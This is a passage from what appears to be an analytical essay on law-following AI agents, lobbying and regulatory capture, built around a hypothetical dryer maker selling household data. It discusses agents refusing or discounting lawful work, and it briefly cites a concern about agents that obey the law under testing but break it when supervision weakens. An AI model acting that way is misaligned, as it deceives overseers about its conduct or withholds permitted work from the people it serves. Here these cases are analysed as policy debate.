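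If Blackhawk is right, the most important protection against AI-assisted lobbying would be equal treatment of everyone's requests. A household's AI-drafted petition would go through the same process as Tarn's, and Tarn would lose the advantage of its private meetings. Equal treatment is hard to reconcile with *Knight*, which lets officials choose whom to hear. It would also be hard to administer, because Congress can't examine millions of AI-drafted petitions individually and would need a way to group them without ignoring unusual ones.

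In *Citizens United*, the Court rejected equalizing influence as a reason to limit political spending, which is a problem for any law that restricts powerful speakers for that reason. Blackhawk's argument partly avoids this problem because it would change what Congress owes petitioners instead of limiting what they may say.

In *Lobbying, Rent-Seeking, and the Constitution* (2012), Richard Hasen proposed the public's interest in reducing rent-seeking as a reason to limit lobbying that courts might accept after *Citizens United*. Rent-seeking means using political influence to gain wealth at others' expense without producing anything of value. Lobbyists make these transfers of wealth easier, and many small ones can harm the economy. Hasen thought this interest could justify some targeted rules, such as limits on lobbyists' fundraising for politicians or on former officials becoming lobbyists.

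A court that accepted this reason would need a way to tell rent-seeking from useful advocacy. When Tarn asks for a looser limit, it may be seeking a favor or correcting the Department's cost estimate, and the request could look the same either way. Total spending would be a misleading measure, because it can rise when the weaker side gains ground, as in the lottery contest described earlier. Hasen's argument therefore supports rules about money and personal connections more strongly than it supports a general limit on AI drafting.

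### Access as a condition in the European Union

The European Union focuses more on access. Under a 2021 agreement between the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission, lobbyists must join a public transparency register before they can do certain things, such as meet a commissioner. They report whom they represent, which EU policies they work on and roughly how much they spend. A code of conduct forbids them to give misleading information, and serious violations can lead to removal from the register.

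The agreement's definition of lobbying includes organizing grassroots campaigns, which the main US law leaves out. But registration is required only for certain kinds of access, so an unregistered firm can still send emails. The register doesn't require lobbyists to label text written with AI.

US officials could probably adopt a similar condition for meetings, since *Knight* lets them decide whom to meet. They would have less freedom to exclude lobbyists altogether. In *Autor v. Pritzker* (2014), a federal appeals court let lobbyists challenge a policy that kept them off government advisory committees, because the policy made them choose between serving and exercising their right to petition.

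### When a developer declines the work

The First Amendment restricts governments, not private companies. An AI company can therefore decide that its model will not write mass comments or lobbying letters, even though Congress probably can't impose the same restriction. OpenAI's limits on the use of its products for lobbying, for example, don't have to pass strict scrutiny.

This freedom depends on the decision being the company's own. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf. The NRA had accused a New York regulator of pressuring insurers to cut ties with it. An official who threatened a developer to make its model stop helping one side of a debate could face the same objection. A statute requiring every AI agent to refuse lawful lobbying work would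 have to pass the tests that apply to a ban.

Voluntary refusals also have weaknesses. Tarn could switch to an open-weight model run on its own computers, while a household might have only the chatbot that refused. AI developers also lobby on AI regulation, so a developer that chooses which influence work to decline could hinder its own opponents. Refusing to invent commenters or sign people's names without permission would raise fewer concerns, because people can petition the government without doing either.

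## Arguments about law as the standard when the regulated can change it

The main objection to relying on law-following AI to restrain powerful firms is that a company's duty to obey a rule lasts only until the company lawfully gets the rule changed. How much the duty restrains the company depends on how long the change takes, how likely it is and what it costs. Defenders of the proposal reply that they propose law only as a minimum standard, and that any other standard for AI agents can be rewritten too.

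### One refusal and three ways around it

Suppose Tarn's newer dryers connect to the internet and record when they run, which reveals when people are at home, and suppose a state law forbids selling this data without the household's consent. A data broker offers Tarn $500,000 a month for the records of 400,000 households, and Tarn expects the offer to last five years. When a manager tells Tarn's AI agent to send the files, the agent refuses because the sale would be illegal.

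The manager then asks for lawful ways to make the sale possible. The state's privacy office could grant Tarn a waiver, or issue guidance that records without names don't count as household data. The legislature could also amend the statute. The agent can lawfully help with all three. The delays and chances below are invented, and the last column averages over success and failure, which for the waiver is 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 60.

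| Route | Delay if it succeeds | Chance of success | Sales lost during the delay | Average protection over 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver | 3 months | 30% | $1.5 million | 42.9 months |
| Guidance | 6 months | 50% | $3 million | 33 months |
| Statute | 36 months | 10% | $18 million | 57.6 months |

The refusal gives households three months of privacy if Tarn wins the waiver, and three years if Tarn has to wait for a new statute. On average, guidance leaves households worst off because Tarn is more likely to get it, even though it takes longer than a waiver.

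If Tarn pursues all three routes at once, and success on one doesn't affect the others, average protection falls to about 23 months. Cheap AI labor may matter most by making these parallel attempts affordable. Faster drafting doesn't shorten the waiting time that makes up much of each delay, but a company that could once afford one attempt may now afford three. Routes that are unlikely to succeed, such as amending the statute, become worth trying, just as smaller provisions in Congress become worth pursuing when lobbying gets cheaper.

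The refusal delays the sale and means Tarn has to ask a public body for permission, which gives a consumer group or a reporter a chance to find out. The privacy office could also attach conditions to the waiver, such as removing the time of day from the records. An agent that obeyed any order would have sent the files the same day, and probably nobody outside Tarn would have known.

The agent also has to keep refusing while the request is pending. O'Keefe and colleagues consider agents that judge legality by predicting how a court would rule. They would not want such an agent to count on bribing a judge, hiding evidence or persuading the president to pardon it. By the same reasoning, expecting to get the waiver would not allow Tarn's agent to sell the data early. Guidance might not end the refusal either. An agency can't override a statute, so the agent should still refuse if the guidance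 plainly contradicted the statute.

The speed argument is much weaker for the laws O'Keefe and colleagues care about most. Tarn might get a data waiver in three months, but it has no realistic chance of legalizing fraud or extortion. O'Keefe and colleagues want a "minimally viable" policy that prevents some of the worst outcomes and leaves time for courts and legislatures to fix the rest. But for problems like the data sale, this means relying on the same institutions Tarn is trying to influence.

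### When agents obey rules that people bend

Strict obedience can increase the pressure to change a rule. Suppose Tarn's human staff would have ignored the data law four months out of five, so that it cost Tarn an average of $100,000 a month in lost sales. With an agent that always obeys, the law costs $500,000 a month, which gives Tarn five times as much reason to get rid of it.

In their report on the 2025 workshop, O'Keefe and colleagues point out that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of. They cite a speed camera that Zurich scrapped after it issued millions in fines. They also warn that automated monitoring of compliance with Europe's privacy law could give force to rarely enforced rules in ways legislators never intended. Some of the rules that people repeal in response will deserve repeal. But a company losing $500,000 a month can organize a campaign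 much more easily than the households a privacy rule protects.

### When institutions need people less

The data example assumes that Tarn's power stays the same from one campaign to the next. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that it may grow. In their account, economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. Voting and consumer choice give people direct control, but governments also need citizens to pay taxes and staff offices, and soldiers and officials can refuse orders. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Kulveit and colleagues expect a similar change if AI takes over most work, even if every AI system does what its operator asks.

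Kulveit and colleagues also argue that economic and political power reinforce each other. Companies that profit from replacing workers with AI can use the money to influence policy and public opinion, and favorable policies bring them more money. The authors warn that the ties between institutions, which might let the state keep such companies in check, can also serve harmful ends. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its wealth to influence policy and public attitudes. Redistribution could also create a new problem, because citizens supported by taxes on AI profits would depend on a state that no longer depends on them.

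Law-following AI would still refuse illegal orders, which is one of the checks that Kulveit and colleagues fear losing. But human officials also use discretion when an order is lawful. A clerk who thinks a waiver will hurt people may ask awkward questions or read its terms narrowly. An agent that checks only whether an action is legal would apply the waiver as written. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that AI-drafted law could become too complex for citizens to understand without AI.

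*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues, like others who describe gradual scenarios, assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while companies still needed most of their workers, governments would still need taxpayers. The objection is weaker against the narrower claim about lobbying, because existing models can make lobbying cheaper.

Power can also reinforce itself without growing indefinitely. Karam Kang's estimate for energy lobbying implies an average return of about $2.30 per dollar spent. If a company puts 10 percent of that return, and of each later one, back into lobbying, the original dollar leads to a total of about $1.30 in lobbying. The spending would grow without limit only if the company reinvested more than about 43 percent and its returns never fell. They probably would fall, because companies tend to pursue the best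 opportunities first. Companies also oppose each other, and a rival that doesn't sell data might fight Tarn's waiver.

Kulveit and colleagues argue from historical examples and incentives, so their argument shows how power could build up but not how fast. They recommend measuring AI's role in lobbying and the complexity of legislation, which would help test the argument.

### Every standard has an author

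O'Keefe and colleagues defend law as the standard by comparing it with the alternatives. If an agent follows only the intentions of its principal, Tarn, then Tarn sets the standard and can change it with one instruction. If the agent follows values chosen by its developer, the developer sets it. In early 2024, for example, Google's Gemini produced images of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943 after Google had tried to make its pictures of people more varied. Critics concluded that such products reflect the politics of the people who make them.

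Kolt and colleagues use Anthropic to show how a developer's standard can change. Anthropic's original constitution for its Claude models, published in 2023, included principles based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The revised constitution does not incorporate such texts. Whether or not the revision was an improvement, no legislature voted on either version. Some developers have consulted the public about their principles, but someone still has to choose the participants and the questions.

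Outsiders can contest law more easily than a developer's code. A household can read the same statute as Tarn, argue that the privacy office had no power to grant the waiver, and ask a court to decide. There is no comparable procedure for a dispute over an instruction to "respect privacy" in such a code.

The argument from legitimacy is stronger for some kinds of law than for others. O'Keefe and colleagues quote Justice Neil Gorsuch, who wrote that the framers of the US Constitution divided the legislature so that new laws would need broad support. That requirement is a good reason to respect an act of Congress but a much weaker reason to respect a waiver signed by one official, even though the waiver changes what Tarn's agent may do just as effectively.

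Kolt and colleagues see it as an advantage that the standard updates "automatically" when lawmakers amend the law. This also lets a company change its agents' behavior by changing the law. But they don't claim that legal compliance is enough. They note that law covers only a small part of what a community values, and that agents that never challenged entrenched legal interpretations could create new problems. O'Keefe and colleagues likewise think some disobedience is probably necessary for legal systems to evolve.

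Neither group has a full answer to bad or manipulated law. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that the law's moral legitimacy is imperfect and quote John Nay's remark that law reflects the "path-dependent structure of political power". Kolt and colleagues list unjust laws and the role of AI in lawmaking among the field's open questions. The workshop report raises but doesn't settle the question of how agents should handle rules that divide benefits between consumers and corporations. It also mentions a concern that requiring private companies to use law-following AI could favor established firms.

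O'Keefe and colleagues address one way that power over the law could become too concentrated. If every law-following agent adopted a single judge's interpretation, that judge could change the behavior of all of them at once. They suggest sending disputes over interpretation to a panel of randomly chosen judges from around the country. They also suggest that courts could set aside regulatory directives that come from AI henchmen, agents that break the law for their principals. Neither measure would affect a waiver that Tarn won with the honest help of a law-following agent.

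### The letter and the spirit

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, accepts that the law could impose duties on AI agents without making them legal persons, since Spain and the United Kingdom already treat some investment funds similarly. But she doubts that choosing law as the standard avoids the difficulty of choosing values, because laws can lag behind social change, reflect the biases of dominant groups and conflict across borders.

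Hernandez Delgado also argues that O'Keefe and colleagues leave it unclear whether agents should follow the letter of the law or its spirit. An agent that follows the letter may satisfy the wording while defeating the purpose. If the statute forbids "selling" dryer data, for example, the agent might trade the records for free advertising. An agent that follows the spirit has to work out what the rule is for, which in her view brings back the contested moral judgments that law was supposed to avoid.

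This second point goes too far. Judges look for a law's purpose in its text, its history and earlier cases, which is a narrower task than deciding what is best for everyone. Other people can check an agent's reading against the same sources. But following the spirit of the law is less effective against captured law than against loopholes in good laws. If Tarn drafted an exemption, the exemption's purpose may be to let Tarn sell the data.

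Hernandez Delgado's technical objection is more serious. An agent might learn to obey the law during tests and break it when supervision weakens. Households would then not get even the three months of privacy that the waiver example assumes. She recommends tests to detect such behavior and monitoring after deployment.

### Rules that are harder to change

One fix is to give more weight to parts of the law that are hard to amend. Changing the US Constitution normally takes two-thirds of each chamber of Congress and three-quarters of the states. But most US constitutional rights restrain governments, so Tarn's data sale would not violate them. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights explicitly covers personal data and is also hard to amend. Courts can still narrow a right by reinterpreting it.

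Dickinson thinks large companies are likely to capture statutes written for one technology, so he prefers general law, such as contract and tort law. If Tarn promised customers that it would never sell their data, a waiver from the privacy office would not necessarily cancel that promise. But Tarn could drop the promise from the terms for its next model, and general law might then offer households little protection.

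Making formal rules harder to change can also backfire. Dickinson describes how growing procedural burdens have led agencies to avoid rulemaking and rely on guidance and informal enforcement. If the state made its privacy statute almost impossible to amend, Tarn would have even more reason to seek guidance or a waiver, which get less public scrutiny.

### A waiting period for loosened rules

Lawmakers or developers could make AI agents wait before acting on a loosened rule. With a 12-month wait, Tarn's agent could act on the waiver after 15 months instead of three, and average protection would rise from 42.9 to 46.5 months. Kolt and colleagues note that some technical methods can add or remove legal constraints quickly when the law changes. A developer could therefore apply stricter rules at once and delay looser ones.

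Once Tarn has the waiver, it can get around the agent's waiting period by having an employee lawfully send the files. A waiting period would work better for tasks too large for people to do by hand, such as writing to each of the 400,000 households individually. But it would also delay changes that benefit the public, such as the repeal of a licensing rule that keeps out new competitors. Limiting the wait to waivers and guidance would delay fewer of these changes.

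### Disclosure and help for the other side

Officials would learn little from a label marking lobbying as AI-assisted once most firms use AI. It would help more to publish Tarn's waiver request the day it arrives, with the exact wording Tarn wants and the names of everyone paying for the campaign, so that opponents know what to look for. But disclosure doesn't slow Tarn down unless somebody reads the request and objects.

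A consumer group could use an AI agent to watch for such requests and draft objections. If this cut Tarn's chance of getting the waiver from 30 to 15 percent, average protection would rise to about 51 months, more than with a one-year waiting period. Kulveit and colleagues similarly propose AI delegates that represent people's interests and can keep up with automated competitors.

The group would still need money and facts that only Tarn has, such as how accurately the records show when a home is empty. A grant could pay for the agent, and the privacy office could require Tarn to release sample records with its request. Citizens would also need to trust that their AI delegates represent them faithfully. Kulveit and colleagues warn that giving citizens more direct influence does not always produce better results, partly because AI could also manipulate what people want.

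### Ethical limits on top of legal ones

A developer could also design the agent to refuse some lawful actions. Tarn's agent might decline to sell records of when people are home, even after the waiver, because burglars or stalkers could use them. Unlike the other fixes, this one could keep protecting households after Tarn won the legal change.

The workshop report discusses a related idea based on fiduciary duties, which require someone, such as a trustee, to act in another's interest. An AI agent could owe such duties to a broad group that might include the general public. Tarn's agent would then have to consider the households as well as Tarn. This might catch harms that the law misses, but someone would have to decide how much weight to give each group's interests.

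Ethical limits also bring back the problem of who writes the rules. A developer can loosen its own rules faster than Tarn can get a waiver. Tarn can also switch to a more permissive model, as it could if a developer declined lobbying work. A short public list of specific limits, with advance notice of any change, would be easier to contest than a general instruction to behave ethically.

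## Arguments about whether an AI should discount law its principal shaped

An AI agent could give a law less weight because its principal helped write it. This would let the agent keep protecting people after a company had won the legal change it wanted. The merit of this idea depends largely on whether the law permits something or requires it.

### Permissions and duties

Suppose Tarn wins two favors from a state legislature. Tarn's lobbyist wrote the first, which exempts "records shared for energy research" from the law against selling dryer records without the household's consent. The second is a licensing rule that lets only manufacturer-certified technicians repair dryers, which shuts out independent repair shops.

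If Tarn's agent disregards the exemption, it keeps the records private. This is stricter than the law requires, but legal, because nobody has to use an exemption. An agent that disregarded the licensing rule, however, would break the law by booking an uncertified technician.

Tarn has little reason to break a rule it lobbied for, so an agent tempted to break it would usually work for a repair shop. That agent may be right that the rule exists to protect Tarn. But many other principals would like to hear the same about rules that cost them money, and an agent that accepted the argument too easily would become an AI henchman. The shop's agent can instead help the shop sue or campaign for repeal. Tarn's own agent could decline to report uncertified technicians to the state, which is normally legal too.

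Kolt and colleagues want agents to disobey some laws, such as those that support genocide. A law requiring a repair license is far less harmful, so the serious case for discounting law that a principal shaped concerns what the law permits.

### Four policies for one exemption

A university studying when households use electricity wants to buy Tarn's records, and so does the data broker from the earlier example. The broker publishes a short yearly report on energy use, and Tarn's lawyers say this makes the sale to the broker "research". Tarn also wants to widen the exemption through a "Home Energy Research Alliance" that it secretly funds. Suppose a court would probably agree with the lawyers, and that the secret funding is legal.

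| Agent's policy | University | Broker | Secretly funded campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give all valid law full weight | Sends records | Sends records | Helps |
| Read the exemption narrowly | Sends records | Refuses | Helps |
| Decline to rely on the exemption | Refuses | Refuses | Helps |
| Give full weight, but limit help with covert influence | Sends records | Sends records | Refuses |

Declining to rely on the exemption is the bluntest policy. It blocks a useful study and binds only Tarn, since four rival manufacturers that never lobbied for the exemption could still sell their records to the broker. If agents refused whoever they worked for, their developers would in effect have repealed part of a statute.

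Limiting covert influence does not affect an exemption that Tarn already has. But a developer could combine this limit with a narrow reading, since the limit governs how Tarn seeks new law and the narrow reading governs how Tarn uses existing law.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that law and AI alignment both need democratic representation and predictable limits on powerful decision-makers. These needs conflict here because an agent that discounts the exemption may serve the public better but is less predictable than one that applies it as written.

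### The case for full weight

Most drivers treat a speed limit as a reason to slow down without checking whether the number is right. *A Few Words on Authority* quotes H. L. A. Hart, who called legal reasons of this kind "content independent and peremptory", meaning that they apply whatever the rule's content and cut off further deliberation.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argued that an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. The authority is normally legitimate if those people act on their reasons better by following its directives than by relying on their own judgment. The directives then replace those reasons instead of being added to them. For example, if state engineers know more about fires than Tarn does, Tarn does better to follow their limit on vent temperature than to set its own. An agent that reconsidered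 whether to follow a rule whenever it disliked the rule's history would lose that benefit.

Raz's test can also count against captured law, because a sentence that Tarn wrote to sell records doesn't help anyone weigh household privacy. Raz's theory is mainly about directives, and an exemption doesn't direct anyone to do anything, so an agent that leaves it unused doesn't defy the legislature.

The licensing rule might fail Raz's test too, which would leave the repair shop with less reason to obey it. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that the test doesn't capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), Jeremy Waldron argues that law deserves respect because people who disagree about justice still need common rules, and a vote gives each person's opinion equal weight. On this view, a shop owner who ignores the result puts their own opinion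 above everyone else's. Waldron also argues that a large assembly has few shared intentions beyond the text it voted on, which makes it harder to justify discounting a sentence because of who drafted it.

This argument is weaker when legislators didn't notice the sentence. If an ally of Tarn adds it to a thousand-page bill the night before the vote, the members never disagreed about it, so the vote didn't settle a disagreement. Still, they chose to pass the bill, and members of Congress almost never read the wording of tax bills either. If unread text deserved less respect, much of the tax code would be in doubt.

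Giving a law full weight doesn't have to mean obeying it in every emergency. *Law's Authority is not a Claim to Preemption* (2013) argues that law doesn't claim to override all other reasons, based on the necessity defense, which can protect someone who broke a rule to prevent a greater harm. But a court applies that defense to one person's emergency, so it is a poor model for setting aside a provision because of its origins.

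### When the developer decides which laws count

An agent's view of which laws are captured would depend heavily on its training. If agents discounted captured laws, AI developers would therefore have a say over which laws count, even though they lobby too. For example, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California law that required the kind of safety framework Anthropic already had. A Claude model that discounted captured law would have to decide whether SB 53 was captured, using judgment that Anthropic had trained.

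Kolt and colleagues warn that agents that choose which laws to follow could make the law more ambiguous, undermine its equal application and eventually erode the rule of law. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that an agent relying on its own legal judgment might reach "radically unorthodox" conclusions and act on them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously, and says the company wants them to follow a chain of command.

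These warnings are weaker when an agent only declines to do something the law permits. But a developer that doesn't want its model to help sell people's records could include that limit in a public list, which would also apply to Tarn's rivals.

### Reading favors narrowly

In *Democracy and Distrust* (1980), John Hart Ely argued that courts should leave most policy choices to elected bodies but step in when the political process is defective. This happens when those in power block the channels of political change, or when a majority systematically disadvantages a minority. Kolt and colleagues cite Ely when they ask whether AI agents should uphold tax laws that mainly harm a politically powerless minority. They leave the question open.

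Tarn's exemption doesn't fit this theory well, because the households it harms are a majority. None of them has enough at stake to organize, a problem Mancur Olson described. Bruce Ackerman argued in *Beyond Carolene Products* (1985) that large, scattered groups can be politically weaker than small, close-knit ones. But if that counts as a defect, much ordinary economic legislation is defective. Ely also had judges in mind, who hear both sides and publish their reasons, whereas Tarn's agent may hear only from Tarn.

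Jonathan Macey proposed a milder remedy in *Promoting Public-Regarding Legislation Through Statutory Interpretation* (1986). Interest groups often present a favor as a public benefit, because an open favor would attract opposition. Macey wanted courts to interpret such a statute according to its stated purpose. "Energy research" would then cover the university but probably not the broker. To include the broker, Tarn would have to ask for "sales to commercial data brokers" and defend those words in committee.

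William Eskridge reached a similar conclusion in *Politics Without Romance* (1988) by looking at who gains from a statute and who loses. He recommended that courts read a statute narrowly if it benefits a small group and burdens a scattered public, as Tarn's exemption does.

The analogy with courts fails because a court's reading applies to everyone, which gives lobbyists a reason to draft openly. One agent's reading affects only its principal, who can hand the task to an employee. And once Tarn gets the words "commercial data brokers" into the statute, the text leaves no room for a narrow reading. A deeper objection, raised by Einer Elhauge in 1991, is that a judge can't say a group has too much influence without some view of how much it ought to have, and theories of interest groups don't supply one.

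American courts don't follow Macey and Eskridge consistently. In *Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2018), a case about overtime pay at car dealerships, the Supreme Court refused to read exemptions from the overtime law narrowly and called for a "fair" reading. O'Keefe and colleagues consider an agent that predicts how courts would rule, and compare its predictions to an "Erie guess", in which a federal judge estimates how a state's highest court would decide a question of state law. After *Encino*, such an agent would often give the exemption full weight. A developer that wanted a narrow reading would have to add it as a separate rule and admit that the rule was stricter than the law.

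### Drafters and self-dealers

When a contract term has two reasonable meanings, courts generally prefer the one that works against the party that supplied it. Insurance companies lose many disputes this way. Under the same rule, Tarn's agent could choose the meaning of "research" that favors households, since Tarn supplied the word.

But a statute isn't a contract between Tarn and the households. The legislature adopted the sentence as its own, and other people, including small firms that had no part in writing it, may depend on the broader meaning. Courts also tend to use the contract rule only after other evidence of meaning has failed to settle the question.

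A closer case is *Charles River Bridge v. Warren Bridge* (1837), in which the owners of a Boston toll bridge argued that their state charter implied a promise not to authorize a competing bridge. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that a company can claim only the privileges that a public grant clearly gives it. This reasoning didn't require proof that the owners had captured the legislature. An agent could likewise read every special privilege of its principal narrowly, whoever wrote it. The *Encino* decision suggests that courts wouldn't extend this approach to every statutory exemption, but an agent could still adopt it out of caution.

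Self-dealing law covers people who are on both sides of a transaction. A director who sells land to her own company may have to prove that the price was fair, unless disinterested directors or shareholders approved the sale with full knowledge of her interest. By analogy, Tarn's exemption would deserve more trust if legislators knew who had written it, what it would allow and how much Tarn stood to gain.

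Directors owe their company loyalty, but Tarn owes the public no such duty when it lobbies, which weakens this analogy. Self-dealing rules fit the legislator who took Tarn's help better than they fit Tarn. Informed approval is still valuable in Tarn's case, and it depends on legislators and the public learning who wrote the text.

### What an agent could know

Tarn's agent might have better evidence than any outside researcher. If it can search Tarn's files, it could find the lobbyist's draft, the emails to a senator's staff and a memo estimating what the broker would pay, and compare them with public hearings and lobbying reports.

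These files could show who wrote the exemption, but that wouldn't be enough to prove capture. Most laws have authors with a stake in them, and revised federal rules often contain wording from comments. By Carpenter and Moss's definition, the agent would also have to show that Tarn repeatedly moved policy away from the public interest. Tarn would reply that energy research lowers everyone's bills. A privacy group would call that a pretext, and the manufacturers would accuse the group of wanting to stop useful research.

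Influence is also a matter of degree. Tarn may have written the whole sentence, suggested one word, or only told a senator's staff about a problem. Committee members may then have changed the text for their own reasons. Any threshold for discounting would treat some nearly identical provisions differently.

Even a fairly good test would produce many false alarms. Suppose firms helped to write 1,000 exemptions, of which 100 are captured. If an agent recognizes 80 of the captured exemptions but wrongly flags 15 percent of the other 900, it flags 215, of which 135, or 63 percent, are legitimate. An agent that declines to rely on flagged exemptions would block every use of those 135, while one that reads them narrowly would block only the doubtful uses.

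Raz's account of authority requires that people be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. Placani criticizes this condition in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. An agent that discounts captured law would similarly need reliable beliefs about whether each provision was captured.

Firms would also adapt. If agents penalized Tarn for what its files revealed, Tarn would keep its lobbying records where the agent couldn't search, or leave the drafting to a trade association. The policy would then do the most harm to companies that keep open records. An agent could avoid this problem by interpreting all of its principal's special privileges narrowly, because it wouldn't need to know who wrote them. But firms would then lose some lawful business whenever the text was ambiguous.

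### Leaving the finding to courts or agencies

A court can hear from both sides, order Tarn to hand over documents and publish a decision that others can appeal. But American courts have long been reluctant to ask how a law came about. In 1795 Georgia's legislature sold about 35 million acres to land companies that had bribed many of its members. A new legislature canceled the sale. In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), the Supreme Court ruled for later buyers of the land and declined to examine the legislators' motives in a dispute between private parties.

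Courts sometimes look instead at what a law does. In 2013 a federal appeals court sided with Louisiana monks who made wooden caskets and struck down a rule that let only licensed funeral homes sell them. It held that protecting an industry from competition is not in itself a legitimate purpose. Nine years earlier, another appeals court had upheld a similar rule in Oklahoma, remarking that handing out economic favors to local industries was "the favored pastime of state and local governments". Since judges with full briefing disagreed about similar rules, an agent is unlikely to settle such questions alone.

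Legislatures could help by recording who benefits from a provision and who drafted it. US House rules already require a list of certain tax breaks in a bill that benefit ten or fewer taxpayers. A state could require sponsors to disclose who drafted an exemption, and could tell courts and agencies to read the exemption narrowly if they don't. An agent that read it narrowly would then be following the law. An agency could also rule on doubtful uses such as the broker's, but Tarn lobbies the privacy office too and might influence its ruling.

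### What writers and developers have published

No writer on law-following AI appears to have proposed a rule for law that an agent's own principal shaped. In their workshop report, O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether an agent should follow a law's text or its purpose, which affects how an agent would read the word "research", but they don't connect the question to lobbying. Kolt and colleagues come closest when they compare AI-written law to regulatory capture. They suggest limiting AI's role in lawmaking and leaving consequential legal decisions to humans. These limits would restrict how agents help to make law but wouldn't determine how much weight agents give it afterward.

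They also discuss aligning agents with international human rights where domestic law may violate them. Human rights treaties, which neither Tarn nor its AI vendor wrote, protect privacy and so could give Tarn's agent a reason to refuse the broker. But the treaties are too general to determine whether sharing a dryer's running times violates them, and they would help little with a repair license.

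Two large developers have published rules on political influence work, and neither mentions discounting law that a customer lobbied for. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is close to the policy of limiting covert influence. It forbids customers from concealing who sponsors messages meant to influence officials, creating fake supporters, or sending officials automated messages at scale that hide their artificial origin. It doesn't ban lobbying in general, so Claude could help Tarn with a signed letter, but work for the secretly funded Alliance would violate the policy.

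The wording of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) goes further, listing "lobbying" among the prohibited uses without defining it. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* define campaigning but not lobbying. They let advocates use OpenAI's products for research, internal memos and drafting speeches that a person will deliver, but forbid fake comments and mass-produced campaign messages. It is unclear whether Tarn could have ChatGPT draft its ninety-page comment on the dryer rule. Read literally, the ban would also stop a consumer group from using ChatGPT to draft its reply. OpenAI may grant approved partners exceptions to some of its restrictions, and if it did so for lobbying, a large company would be better placed than a consumer group to ask for one.

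Rules against deception would not have prevented Tarn's exemption. Tarn's lobbyist could have given the sentence to a friendly senator in a private meeting and been open that Tarn wrote it, and the households still would not have known.
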